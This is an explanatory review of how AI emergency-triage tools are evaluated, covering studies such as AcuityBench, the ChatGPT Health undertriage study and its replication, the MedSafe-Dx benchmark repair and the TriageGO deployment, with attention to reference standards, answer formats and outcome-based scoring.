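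In *Subgroup Differences in Agreement*, Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026) compared a version of ChatGPT with routine triage for 1,960 adults at a Turkish hospital. They explicitly treated the staff's decisions as a description of local practice, not as the truth. The exact match was 71.3%, and the kappa was 0.824, which counts as "almost perfect" on the usual scale. But of the patients whom staff had called urgent, the model rated 37% as non-urgent. An emergency department would want to look into that disagreement, and the kappa alone doesn't show it.

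A model's kappa is also easier to judge when compared with the agreement between clinicians at the same hospital, which varies widely. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* reports a kappa of 0.94 among nurses. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* (Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues, 2024), which covered 100 patients in Israel, reports 0.20 to 0.30 between triage nurses and a senior physician, and 0.10 between GPT-4 and the physician. A model with a kappa of 0.50 would look poor compared with the nurses in the Spanish study but very good compared with those in the Israeli one.

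The tools' large errors are the most informative part of these studies, because label errors are usually small. The two groups of Malaysian paramedics in Lim and colleagues' study never differed by more than one level. Even in Lille, where nurses and physicians rarely agreed, they were more than one level apart in only 47 of 657 cases. Wrong labels could therefore explain some of the level 1 patients whom the GPT-5.2 tool put at level 2, but they can't plausibly explain why the statistical tool put 45.1% of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower.

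Researchers can also use disagreements to choose which records to review. In the Turkish study, the model gave about 192 patients a less urgent level than the staff had, and was more likely to do so for older adults, people with diabetes and people with injuries. A few physicians could review those records within days and decide in each case whether the model or the staff was wrong.

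## Scoring AI against physicians' judgement of written cases

People who ask a chatbot for advice at home have no recorded triage level, so researchers score the chatbot against physicians' ratings of vignettes or real messages. The physicians have time to think and no crowded waiting room to manage, so their ratings should avoid some of the errors in recorded levels. But physicians often disagree about a written case. Chatbots also tend to answer in paragraphs, so someone has to convert each answer into a triage level before scoring it.

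### AcuityBench

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, combined five public datasets into a benchmark of 914 cases. It contains 369 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health questions, and 362 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The rest are 60 invented messages to doctors' offices and 123 vignettes from two earlier studies of symptom checkers and chatbots. Each case has one of four levels:

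- A: stay at home and watch for changes
- B: book an appointment for some time in the next few weeks
- C: get a medical assessment within 24 to 48 hours
- D: leave for an emergency department now

The researchers kept the original dataset's answer for 247 cases. Five members of a panel of 20 emergency physicians independently rated each of the other 667. A physician who was undecided between two neighbouring levels could choose both, such as C/D.

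To find ambiguous cases, the researchers compared each case's five ratings in pairs. The distance between two ratings is the number of levels between them, squared, except that C/D has zero distance from both C and D. A case counts as ambiguous if the average distance across its ten pairs is above 0.75.

Suppose three physicians choose C and two choose D. Six of the ten pairs are one level apart, so the average is 0.6 and the case counts as a consensus. The correct answer is the middle rating, C. A model that sends this patient to the emergency department loses the point for overtriage, although two of the five physicians would have done the same. If four physicians choose C and one chooses A, four pairs are two levels apart, so the average is 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6 and the case counts as ambiguous. A case can therefore count as a consensus when physicians split almost evenly between neighbouring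 levels, but as ambiguous when a single physician is far from the rest.

By this rule, 217 of the 667 cases (33%) were ambiguous. Among the Reddit posts, the share was 37%.

The researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement within cases to the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (average distance between ratings of the same case) / (average distance between ratings picked at random from all cases)

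An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means that two physicians rating the same case differ as much as two rating different cases. Alpha was 0.863 for the 450 consensus cases and 0.041 for the 217 ambiguous ones. The second figure was bound to be low because the researchers had picked those cases for the physicians' disagreement, so it doesn't show that the physicians were guessing. The alpha of 0.545 for all 667 cases better summarizes how well emergency physicians agree on written cases like these.

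### What disagreement does to a benchmark

Some of this disagreement probably comes from missing information. A post about a swollen calf may split a panel only because the writer didn't mention a recent long flight, which a physician could ask about in person. Some disagreement would remain even then, because physicians differ in how much risk they accept. Like physicians judging urgency, the nine severity systems in Hughes and colleagues' comparison rated the same patients very differently.

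Small panels can hide disagreement among physicians. If physicians in general would split 60 to 40 on a case, a panel of three will still be unanimous 28% of the time, and a panel of five 9% of the time. Many published test sets rely on about three people. For example, one emergency clinician and two triage nurses reviewed the 40 written cases that Heerschap and colleagues used to demonstrate SAFE-Triage.

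An ambiguous case has no single right answer to score against. Linzmayer and colleagues asked a physician to review 20 of the most disputed cases, after GPT-5.4 had been given the panel's ratings and had chosen a level for each case. The reviewer agreed with the panel's middle rating in 6 cases and with GPT-5.4's choice in 10. Twenty cases are too few to show that GPT-5.4's ratings are better than the panel's, but they show that a competent physician could score only 30% on such cases when measured against the panel's middle rating.

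The researchers therefore left the ambiguous cases out of the accuracy scores. They had each model answer every case five times and checked whether its answers varied as much as the physicians' did. No model closely matched the physicians, and the models' answers generally varied less. A person whose symptoms would divide a panel of physicians between B, C and D may therefore get C from a chatbot each time they ask.

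### A letter or a paragraph

Linzmayer and colleagues tested 12 models on the 527 cases with a single agreed level. In one format, the model had to answer with a letter. In the other, it replied as it would in a conversation, and GPT-4.1 classified the reply by the level it conveyed.

| Model | Letter: exact match | Letter: undertriage | Prose: exact match | Prose: undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
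| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 14.8% | 71.4% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1% | 5.7% | 74.4% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 10.6% | 76.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 8.2% | 70.0% | 25.2% |
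| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 27.7% | 65.1% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.2% | 17.1% | 66.8% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 35.7% |

Half of the 527 cases are emergencies, so a program that always answered D (emergency) would score 50%, only slightly below Llama's 53.3%.

Every model undertriaged more when it answered in prose. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from first place to sixth, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to first. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the prose answer was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, the models often opened with less urgent advice, such as calling a doctor, and only later listed the signs that should send the person to an emergency department. This pattern helped with minor complaints, and every model overtriaged less in prose.

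Part of the shift could come from how GPT-4.1 classified the replies. To check, two of the researchers independently read 132 of them. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 75% and 84% of the replies they could classify, and with each other on 73%. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to classify replies about as well as a person, and random errors would not push the answers so consistently towards less urgent care. The researchers disagreed about what a reply advised roughly a quarter of the time, even with a written rubric, so a frightened user may well misread it too.

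*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer chatbots on written respiratory cases, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level in 77.3% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. In the 50 responses each gave to high-risk cases, the chatbots undertriaged 8%, 16% and 22% respectively. Grok 4.1 still had a weighted kappa of 0.84. The cases differ from AcuityBench's, so these results can't show whether the newer models have improved.

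### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it two days later. In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot undertriaged 52% of emergencies.

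The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The team then made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes, changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. That made 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct answers, using the four levels that AcuityBench later adopted. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

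Accuracy was 93% for patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% for those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It was 48% for emergencies and 35% for patients who could stay at home. Most errors in the last group were referrals to a routine appointment, and none were referrals to an emergency department. Reassurance from friends or relatives had no significant effect where one level was clearly correct. In the borderline vignettes, it increased the share of shifted answers from 3% to 13%.

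The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 come from four vignettes about two patients. One is a 36-year-old with an asthma attack. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood because the body lacks insulin. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Emergency | Undertriaged |
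|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and torn aorta, in a supplementary test | 0 of 128 |

One asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. If the four textbook emergencies had been part of the main test, the error rate would have been 17% (33 of 192) instead of 52%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to write. Sixteen variants of one asthma attack can show that ChatGPT Health makes a mistake consistently, but not that it makes the same mistake with other diseases.

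Ramaswamy and colleagues reported this concentration and wrote that nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), described 60 scenarios and 960 interactions and said the tool undertriaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, but did not mention that those cases involved two patients. According to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect typical use of the product and that it continuously updates the model.

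The asthma result is still worrying. The man had wheezed for 12 hours and used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. His blood oxygen was 93% to 94%, and his carbon dioxide was slightly raised. During an asthma attack, people usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health's explanation mentioned this warning sign but discounted it because he could speak in full sentences.

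### The replication

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose even if it would normally ask a question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the result came from these instructions.

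The researchers first tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models answered ordinary patient messages in prose. The most striking result came from an asthma case, in which GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the 25 runs in the first format and all 25 in the second, while two Claude models recommended it in every run in both. An early version of the paper concluded from these results that evaluation format, "not model capability", drives triage failure.

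The team then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and the effect went the other way. They used each vignette in its basic variant, a white man with no reassuring relative and no obstacle to care, and tried four formats. These are the answers that sent the patient to the emergency department:

| | Original prompt | Original wording, answer in prose | Patient's wording, answer in prose | Patient's wording, one letter |
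|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Undertriage rate** | **17%** | **35%** | **50%** | **21%** |

Two AI models converted the same prose into letters, and a cell has two numbers where their results differed. The difference matters a great deal in the second column, where one model found undertriage in 11 of 24 answers (46%) and the other in 6 (25%).

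The format made much less difference across all 60 vignettes. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt, 80.6% and 78.7% with the two prose formats, and 84.4% when the models answered a patient's message with one letter.

Every prose answer that counted as undertriage of an emergency had received a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. These replies got a C because the four-level scale has no level for this advice, which is less urgent than "go now" but much more urgent than "within 24 to 48 hours". A patient with a glucose meter who followed the advice could be on the way to hospital within minutes.

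Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate that 60% of the prose answers made the advice depend on information the model had not been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. In a real conversation the patient would reply and the advice might change, but the test stopped after one message. They suggest adding scripted replies to future tests so that the models' questions are answered before scoring. This would be a clear improvement, although a script can't show whether a sick person follows conditional instructions. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that people leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, so their own tidy vignettes may have made the task easier than real use.

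### What the format does not explain

The replication shows that 52% is not a stable rate of missed emergencies, but it does not show that the original prompt caused ChatGPT Health's errors. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' region, so they used other models directly.

The replication's own data suggest that the model matters too. The replication team gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma vignette, with the original prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7, compared with 1 for ChatGPT Health in the original study. The wording and answer format were identical, so they can't explain these differences by themselves. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5.2. The replication team has since changed "not" to "not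 only" in the paper's title. It also acknowledges that each format produced a new answer, so the study can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the advice was scored.

The correct level for the asthma patient is also in dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues created the symptom-only version by removing the measurements, including the low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide that were the best evidence he was in danger, but they kept level D. The physician who audited the replication thought C was appropriate for the two sampled answers on the symptom-only emergencies. The audit doesn't overturn the label, because it was one physician's judgement against that of three who had consulted guidelines. AcuityBench can't resolve the dispute either, because Linzmayer and colleagues copied this study's labels instead of asking their panel to rate the vignettes.

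If either C or D had counted as correct for the asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health's undertriage rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16%. But D is well supported for the version with test results, and ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 variants.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, noting in their paper that a single required letter can't capture the hedged advice an open conversation might produce. Mount Sinai said in February that the team would test updated versions. Ramaswamy and two of the other authors also worked with Linzmayer on a 2026 paper. Linzmayer and colleagues cite it for the point that total accuracy hides the difference between undertriage and overtriage.

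The study also tested the crisis-line banner that ChatGPT Health is meant to show when someone describes suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had named a method, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although blood tests have no bearing on suicide risk. This finding does not depend on the letters, and the replication did not test the banner, so its criticisms do not apply to this finding.

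*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses the same vignettes but asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. This can distinguish a model that underestimates the danger from one that gives a high probability but still advises waiting. For example, a model that estimates a 30% chance of an emergency should advise waiting only if a missed emergency is less than 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency visit. Most physicians would probably set the ratio much higher.

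The analysis leaves out 384 responses for which either C or D was acceptable, so 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies remain. The original study's supplement implies that ChatGPT Health sent about 50 of the 512 non-emergencies (10%) to the emergency department and caught 31 of the 64 emergencies. A more cautious threshold would have caught more emergencies but also raised more false alarms. How many more depends on how well the model's probabilities separate the two groups, and two patients are too few to measure that separation reliably.

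### A disease code as the answer key

Asking several physicians about every case is expensive, so some developers use a rule to set the correct answers. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, describes how such a rule went wrong. Its benchmark gives a model a summary of what an invented patient told a family doctor. The model lists possible diagnoses and can flag one as dangerous. The score depends on whether it raises a flag for the patients who need more than a routine visit.

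The patients come from DDXPlus, a public dataset of computer-generated cases covering 49 conditions. DDXPlus gives each condition a severity from 1 (most severe) to 5. Under the benchmark's first rule, a patient needed escalation if any of the three most likely diagnoses had a severity of 1 or 2.

That rule bases the label on how severe a disease is rated, without considering the patient's symptoms or medication. DDXPlus rates anaemia as benign, so a patient with anaemia who was taking a blood thinner and had black stools, which suggest bleeding in the gut, got a benign label. A patient with laryngitis and no airway symptoms got a dangerous label because the dataset's diagnostic software had listed epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the airway.

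Clinicians who reviewed the models' answers noticed that many of those marked as failures looked reasonable. The company then audited 150 cases. Two AI models judged each case without seeing its label, and the company's authors decided between them when they disagreed. The audit reached a decision on 142 cases, and 37 of those decisions (26%) contradicted the old label. In 25 of the 37, the contradiction arose because each disease had been assigned a single severity.

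The old rule hurt good models' scores most. It counted nine missed dangers against GPT-5.6 Terra, but the audit confirmed only one. The rule was also too lenient on other answers. The benchmark had passed or not scored 140 of the 325 answers that the audit found unsafe.

The new rules still grade each disease, but they also take the patient's findings into account. A case now counts as serious if the patient has black stools, or coughs up blood at age 40 or over. Each rule has to cite a source. When the summary lacks enough information to decide, the company sets the case aside. For example, an anaemic patient who feels faint but reports no bleeding needs a haemoglobin test, which the summary doesn't include.

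The company tested the new rules on 250 fresh cases, and the rules failed three of the criteria it had set in advance. It set aside the group of cases that caused most of the problems and tested the rules on another 250. This time the rules' results matched the AI reviewers' on 196 of 203 decided cases, or 96.6%.

A missed danger now costs 7 points, and an unnecessary escalation or a flag for the wrong danger costs 1. Serious and benign cases each count for half. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what a program would get by flagging a possible heart attack in everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of serious cases, named the wrong danger in 5.3% and escalated 27.7% of benign cases. Its average cost is

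(7 × 0.019 + 0.053 + 0.277) / 2 = 0.23

The program that flags everyone catches every serious case but names the wrong danger in 74.4% of them. It also escalates every benign case, so its penalty is (0.744 + 1) / 2 = 0.87. Opus 5.5's penalty is 0.23, which gives it a score of 100 × (0.87 − 0.23) / 0.87, or about 73.5 using unrounded penalties, the highest of the 20 models. Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 71.1, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored between 68.5 and 69.2. The 900 cases are too few to distinguish these four models from Opus 5.5.

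GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked first and second on an earlier version with a similar severity rule, but now rank 9th and 19th. Newer models explain some of that fall, but Llama 4 Maverick's score of 11.9 is also not far above the score of the program that flags everyone.

The repaired benchmark has two serious weaknesses. First, the new rules set aside 24% of the adult patients in the DDXPlus test set, and those are the harder cases. In the audit, 27% of the models' answers to them were unsafe, compared with 15% for the remaining cases. Second, the benchmark ranks models that were used to build and check it. Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the rules, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra judged the fresh cases. Cortico Health Technologies discloses this and has asked physicians to check the ratings. Until they finish, the 96.6% figure mostly shows that the rules match the judgement of models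 the benchmark ranks.

### Models that return only a decision

Some newer systems return a decision directly instead of composing a reply, so nobody has to interpret their prose, but the wording of the question can still cause problems. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested such models on triage vignettes. Those with at least 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) were right in 97.3% to 100% of cases when they chose from a set of options.

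On a true-or-false question, every model with at least 3 billion parameters answered "true" for all patients at level 1 of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) and "false" for all patients at levels 4 and 5. These models also answered "true" for 72% to 100% of patients at levels 2 and 3. Whether that is overtriage depends on how the question defines an emergency, since a possible heart attack is level 2. The researchers suspected the wording was responsible, so they repeated the test with a question that asked specifically about immediate resuscitation and ruled out the less urgent levels.

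A much smaller model, Laya-421M, had a calibration error of only 0.025 but missed two thirds of the level 1 patients. It achieved the low error by answering "false" for 85% of the vignettes. When few patients have a condition, a model that nearly always answers "false" can be well calibrated and still be useless for triage.

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) compares decision models with language models on a wider range of medical tasks. Its 3,095 triage and care-seeking cases include 1,000 from the Boston emergency records and another 1,000 drawn from a mix of triage records and written vignettes. The study uses each dataset's own reference standard. The scores are best read separately too, because an average would combine agreement with a nurse who saw the patient and agreement with someone who wrote or read a description.

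## Scoring AI against what later happened to patients

Researchers can test a triage tool against what later happened to patients, without asking anyone to judge how urgent each case was. They give the tool the information staff had when past patients arrived and have it estimate each patient's risk. They then check whether the patients it ranked highest were the ones who went to intensive care, died or stayed in hospital.

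This method scores the tool against what later happened to the patient instead of the level the nurse assigned. Suppose a nurse put a woman with an early blood infection at level 3, the tool put her at the more urgent level 2, and by evening she was on a ventilator. The tool would be marked wrong against the nurse's level but right against the outcome. Researchers can also score the nurse and the tool against the same outcomes, much as Eitel and colleagues checked the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) against admissions and deaths in 2003.

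How an AI compares with triage nurses can depend on which outcome is used. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* tested a language model on pairs of children. In 29,447 pairs, one child stayed in hospital and the other went home. The ESI level recorded by nurses correctly identified the child who stayed in 91% of these pairs, and the model did so in 85%. But the model did at least as well as the nurses' levels at predicting longer intensive care stays (5,096 pairs) and death within 30 days (217 pairs).

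### The October 2026 meta-analysis

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage. Most differed too much to combine, but four tested how well AI predicted critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients. Their pooled average AUROC was 0.874.

The confidence interval for that average runs from 0.845 to 0.898. The prediction interval, which runs from 0.803 to 0.922, is more useful to a hospital thinking of buying such a tool because it estimates the AUROC in a new setting. It is wider because 94% of the variation between the four studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Much of that variation came from one large national registry study, and without that study the average is 0.865.

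Each of the four studies also scored conventional triage on its own patients, and the AI's AUROC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120. Part of this gap arises because the AI uses a finer scale. When both patients in a pair are at level 3, a five-level scale can't separate them and gets half a point, the same as guessing would get on average. A risk score in percentages almost always separates them. A tool that has to convert its percentages into five levels before a nurse sees them loses some of this advantage.

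The four studies date from 2018 to 2021, so they tested statistical models trained on triage data rather than the language models that most recent studies examine. When a study didn't name its main model, Ashour and colleagues' review used the one with the highest AUROC on the test data, which could overstate the AI's performance. The review assessed 14 prediction studies for bias and rated only one as low-risk. Many of the studies reported calibration poorly or had never tested their models at another hospital.

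Very high scores warrant suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of 14 studies, found AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.991. It suggests, while calling this speculative, that the top value may come from overfitting, where a model learns patterns specific to its training data, or from leakage, where the data include information from after triage. For example, a drug list that includes drugs given in intensive care would reveal that the patient was admitted there.

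Ashour and colleagues warn that a good AUROC doesn't show that a tool beats conventional triage at the thresholds hospitals would use, improves patients' outcomes or is ready for use.

### From a ranking to a decision

A department can't act on a ranking until someone sets the risk threshold above which staff see patients sooner. A lower threshold moves more critical patients to the front of the queue, but also more stable ones.

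Suppose 500 of 10,000 visits involve a critical illness. Conventional triage catches 80% of them and wrongly escalates 20% of the other 9,500 patients. An AI tool at its chosen threshold catches 85% and wrongly escalates 20.84%:

| Per 10,000 visits | Conventional triage | AI tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cases missed | 100 | 75 | 25 fewer |
| False escalations | 1,900 | 1,980 | 80 more |

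In a department with 100 visits a day, this means one more critical patient caught every four days and four more false escalations every five days. The change in cost is

80 × (cost of a false escalation) − 25 × (cost of a missed case)

Leaving aside its price, the tool is therefore worth using if the benefit of catching one case outweighs the harm of 80 / 25 = 3.2 false escalations. Most people would accept that ratio if a false escalation only means that a doctor sees a stable patient early.

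The values of 25 and 80 are illustrative, but they lie within the ranges that Ashour and colleagues modelled, which were 12 to 38 fewer missed cases and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. The break-even point would be 1.2 false escalations per caught case at the most favourable ends of those ranges and 10 at the least favourable. The team calculated the ranges from published sensitivities and specificities rather than observing them in a hospital, and assumed how common critical illness was where a study had not reported it.

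The model also assigns the same harm to every false escalation. An extra one does little harm on a quiet morning but may delay a seriously ill patient on a crowded evening. The benefit of catching a case varies too. Sax and colleagues found that undertriaged high-acuity adults waited only 8 minutes longer on average, so many patients whom the tool catches would have been fine anyway. If catching a case early helps one patient in ten, 2.5 people benefit from the tool at the 80 false escalations, which is 32 false escalations per person helped.

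Setting the threshold also requires good calibration. If a caught case is worth 20 false escalations, staff should escalate any patient whose risk is above 1 / (1 + 20), or 4.8%. If a tool understated every risk by half, it would show 4% for a patient whose real risk is 8%, and staff would leave that patient waiting. A well-calibrated tool can also lose its calibration over time, as APACHE II did.

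### When treatment removes the evidence

Outcomes have a more basic flaw as a reference standard. Good treatment can prevent the event that would have shown the patient needed urgent care, as adrenaline did for the 20-year-old with anaphylaxis.

This can badly distort a comparison between nurses and AI. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same dangerous infection, and 5% of those who get antibiotics promptly end up in intensive care, compared with 40% of those who wait. A nurse recognises the infection in 80 of them and has them treated at once, so 4 of those 80 go to intensive care, as do 8 of the 20 she misses.

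The nurse flagged 80 of the 100 patients with dangerous infections, but only 4 of the 12 who reached intensive care. A researcher who looks only at those 12 would calculate her sensitivity as 33%. If the researcher then runs an AI tool on the old records and it flags only the 20 patients she missed, its sensitivity is 67%, because 8 of those 20 reached intensive care. The tool scores twice as high as the nurse even though it recognised a quarter as many infections.

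The bias arises because staff acted on the nurse's levels and not the tool's, as is the case whenever researchers score a tool on past records alongside the triage levels that staff used at the time. The effect is small for a massive brain haemorrhage, because the patient will need intensive care wherever the nurse puts them in the queue. It is larger for infections, allergic reactions and low blood sugar, which respond to early treatment.

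A tool that works can also look worse once a hospital starts using it. If 40 of every 100 patients it flagged used to go to intensive care, but only 20 do now because staff treat them earlier, its flags appear half as accurate. If developers retrained the tool on the new records, it would rate such patients as lower risk.

Sax and colleagues counted emergency treatments as outcomes when they assessed nurses' triage. This recovers some of the lost cases, but the label then depends on what doctors chose to do. A randomised trial avoids the problem because researchers don't have to decide which individual patients were urgent. They can have a hospital use the tool on a random half of its shifts and compare deaths and delays with the other half, so an event that the tool prevents counts in its favour.

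### What admission and death leave out

Admission is common and easy to find in records, but it depends on more than illness. An 82-year-old with a mild chest infection may stay overnight because nobody is at home to look after her. A man with chest pain may be admitted to a bed at one hospital but kept in an observation chair for six hours at another. Ashour and colleagues note that local practice influences admission, and they did not pool the five studies that predicted it. The AI models in those studies had AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.93.

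Predicting admission is still useful, because staff who know hours ahead that a patient is coming can get a bed ready. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a two-month test at seven hospitals, with nearly 50,000 visits. The researchers compared a model trained on more than a million earlier visits with assessments by more than 500 nurses. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve its accuracy. But an elderly woman with a broken hip, who is almost certain to be admitted, can usually wait longer than the 20-year-old, who will probably go home.

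Death and intensive care depend less on such arrangements, but they don't capture conditions that threaten something other than life. A 15-year-old boy with a twisted testicle may lose it within hours, but he will probably go home within a day of the operation. A 74-year-old woman with a headache from giant cell arteritis may go blind without ever needing a hospital bed. A patient with a kidney stone may be in agony for hours before passing it. A tool could put all three at the back of the queue without lowering its score on a benchmark that counts only deaths and intensive care.

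A tool also scores higher on this benchmark if it puts dying patients first. A man with advanced cancer who comes in for a blocked feeding tube and dies on the ward nine days later counts as a critical case, even though faster triage would not have changed the outcome. Counting only outcomes within a short period, such as intensive care admission or death within 24 hours, excludes many of these cases, but also some patients whose infection was already dangerous at triage and did not make them critically ill until two days later.

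### A tool in daily use

*Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that nurses were using at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system in Connecticut. It compared 180 days before the tool's introduction with 180 days after. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes the tool and uses the same data to estimate its financial effects.

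The tool, TriageGO, uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival. Within seconds it estimates the chance of three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the risk of critical care or surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the risk of admission to choose a level from 3 to 5. The nurse can ignore the recommendation, which comes with a short explanation.

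Including surgery should help with the boy with the twisted testicle, who needs an operation but not intensive care. However, the lower levels no longer mean what they do in ESI, because they reflect the chance of admission instead of expected resource use.

After its introduction, the nurses' levels changed considerably:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
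| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

(The first row is what remains after subtracting the published counts for levels 3 to 5.)

Nurses used level 3 less and sent many more patients to the fast track. The tool accounted for an estimated 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved, after adjustment for other differences between the periods. This fits Sax and colleagues' finding that overtriaged low-acuity adults stay longer.

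The counts don't show whether nurses became better at identifying critical patients. Visits rose, but the number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, so nurses could have caught more critical patients only by assigning those levels more accurately. Ashour and colleagues cite a separate 2025 evaluation of the same tool by Hinson, Levin and colleagues, which measured nurses' sensitivity directly and suggests that they missed fewer high-risk patients from historically underserved groups. Ashour and colleagues rated that evaluation's risk of bias as serious because it compared the periods before and after without a control group, and other things could have changed between them.

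Taylor and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. The hospitals introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. If a department started on 19 May 2021, the 180 days before would include a pandemic winter, while the 180 days after would cover summer and autumn. Levin acknowledges that unmeasured differences could explain some of the change.

The 9.6% rise in visits is another reason for caution. Levin attributes it to capacity freed by shorter stays, but stays that are 6.1% shorter make room for only about 6.5% more patients, if the average fell as much as the median. The departments must have already had some spare room or found it in another way.

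Levin estimates that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of their costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Levin is entitled to royalties from the tool and works for a subsidiary of Danaher, which sells it. The time saved benefits patients, but it is an outcome for the department, so it can't show whether a critically ill person reached a doctor sooner.

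### One added detail

Researchers can also use outcomes to find out why a model puts the wrong patient first. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas used emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source language models which patient to see first. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), all three performed well above chance.

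This test is harder than the one Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4, where the two patients in each pair had different recorded levels, whereas here the levels could not help. Pairing still can't remove the problem of treatment, because quick care may have kept one of the patients well.

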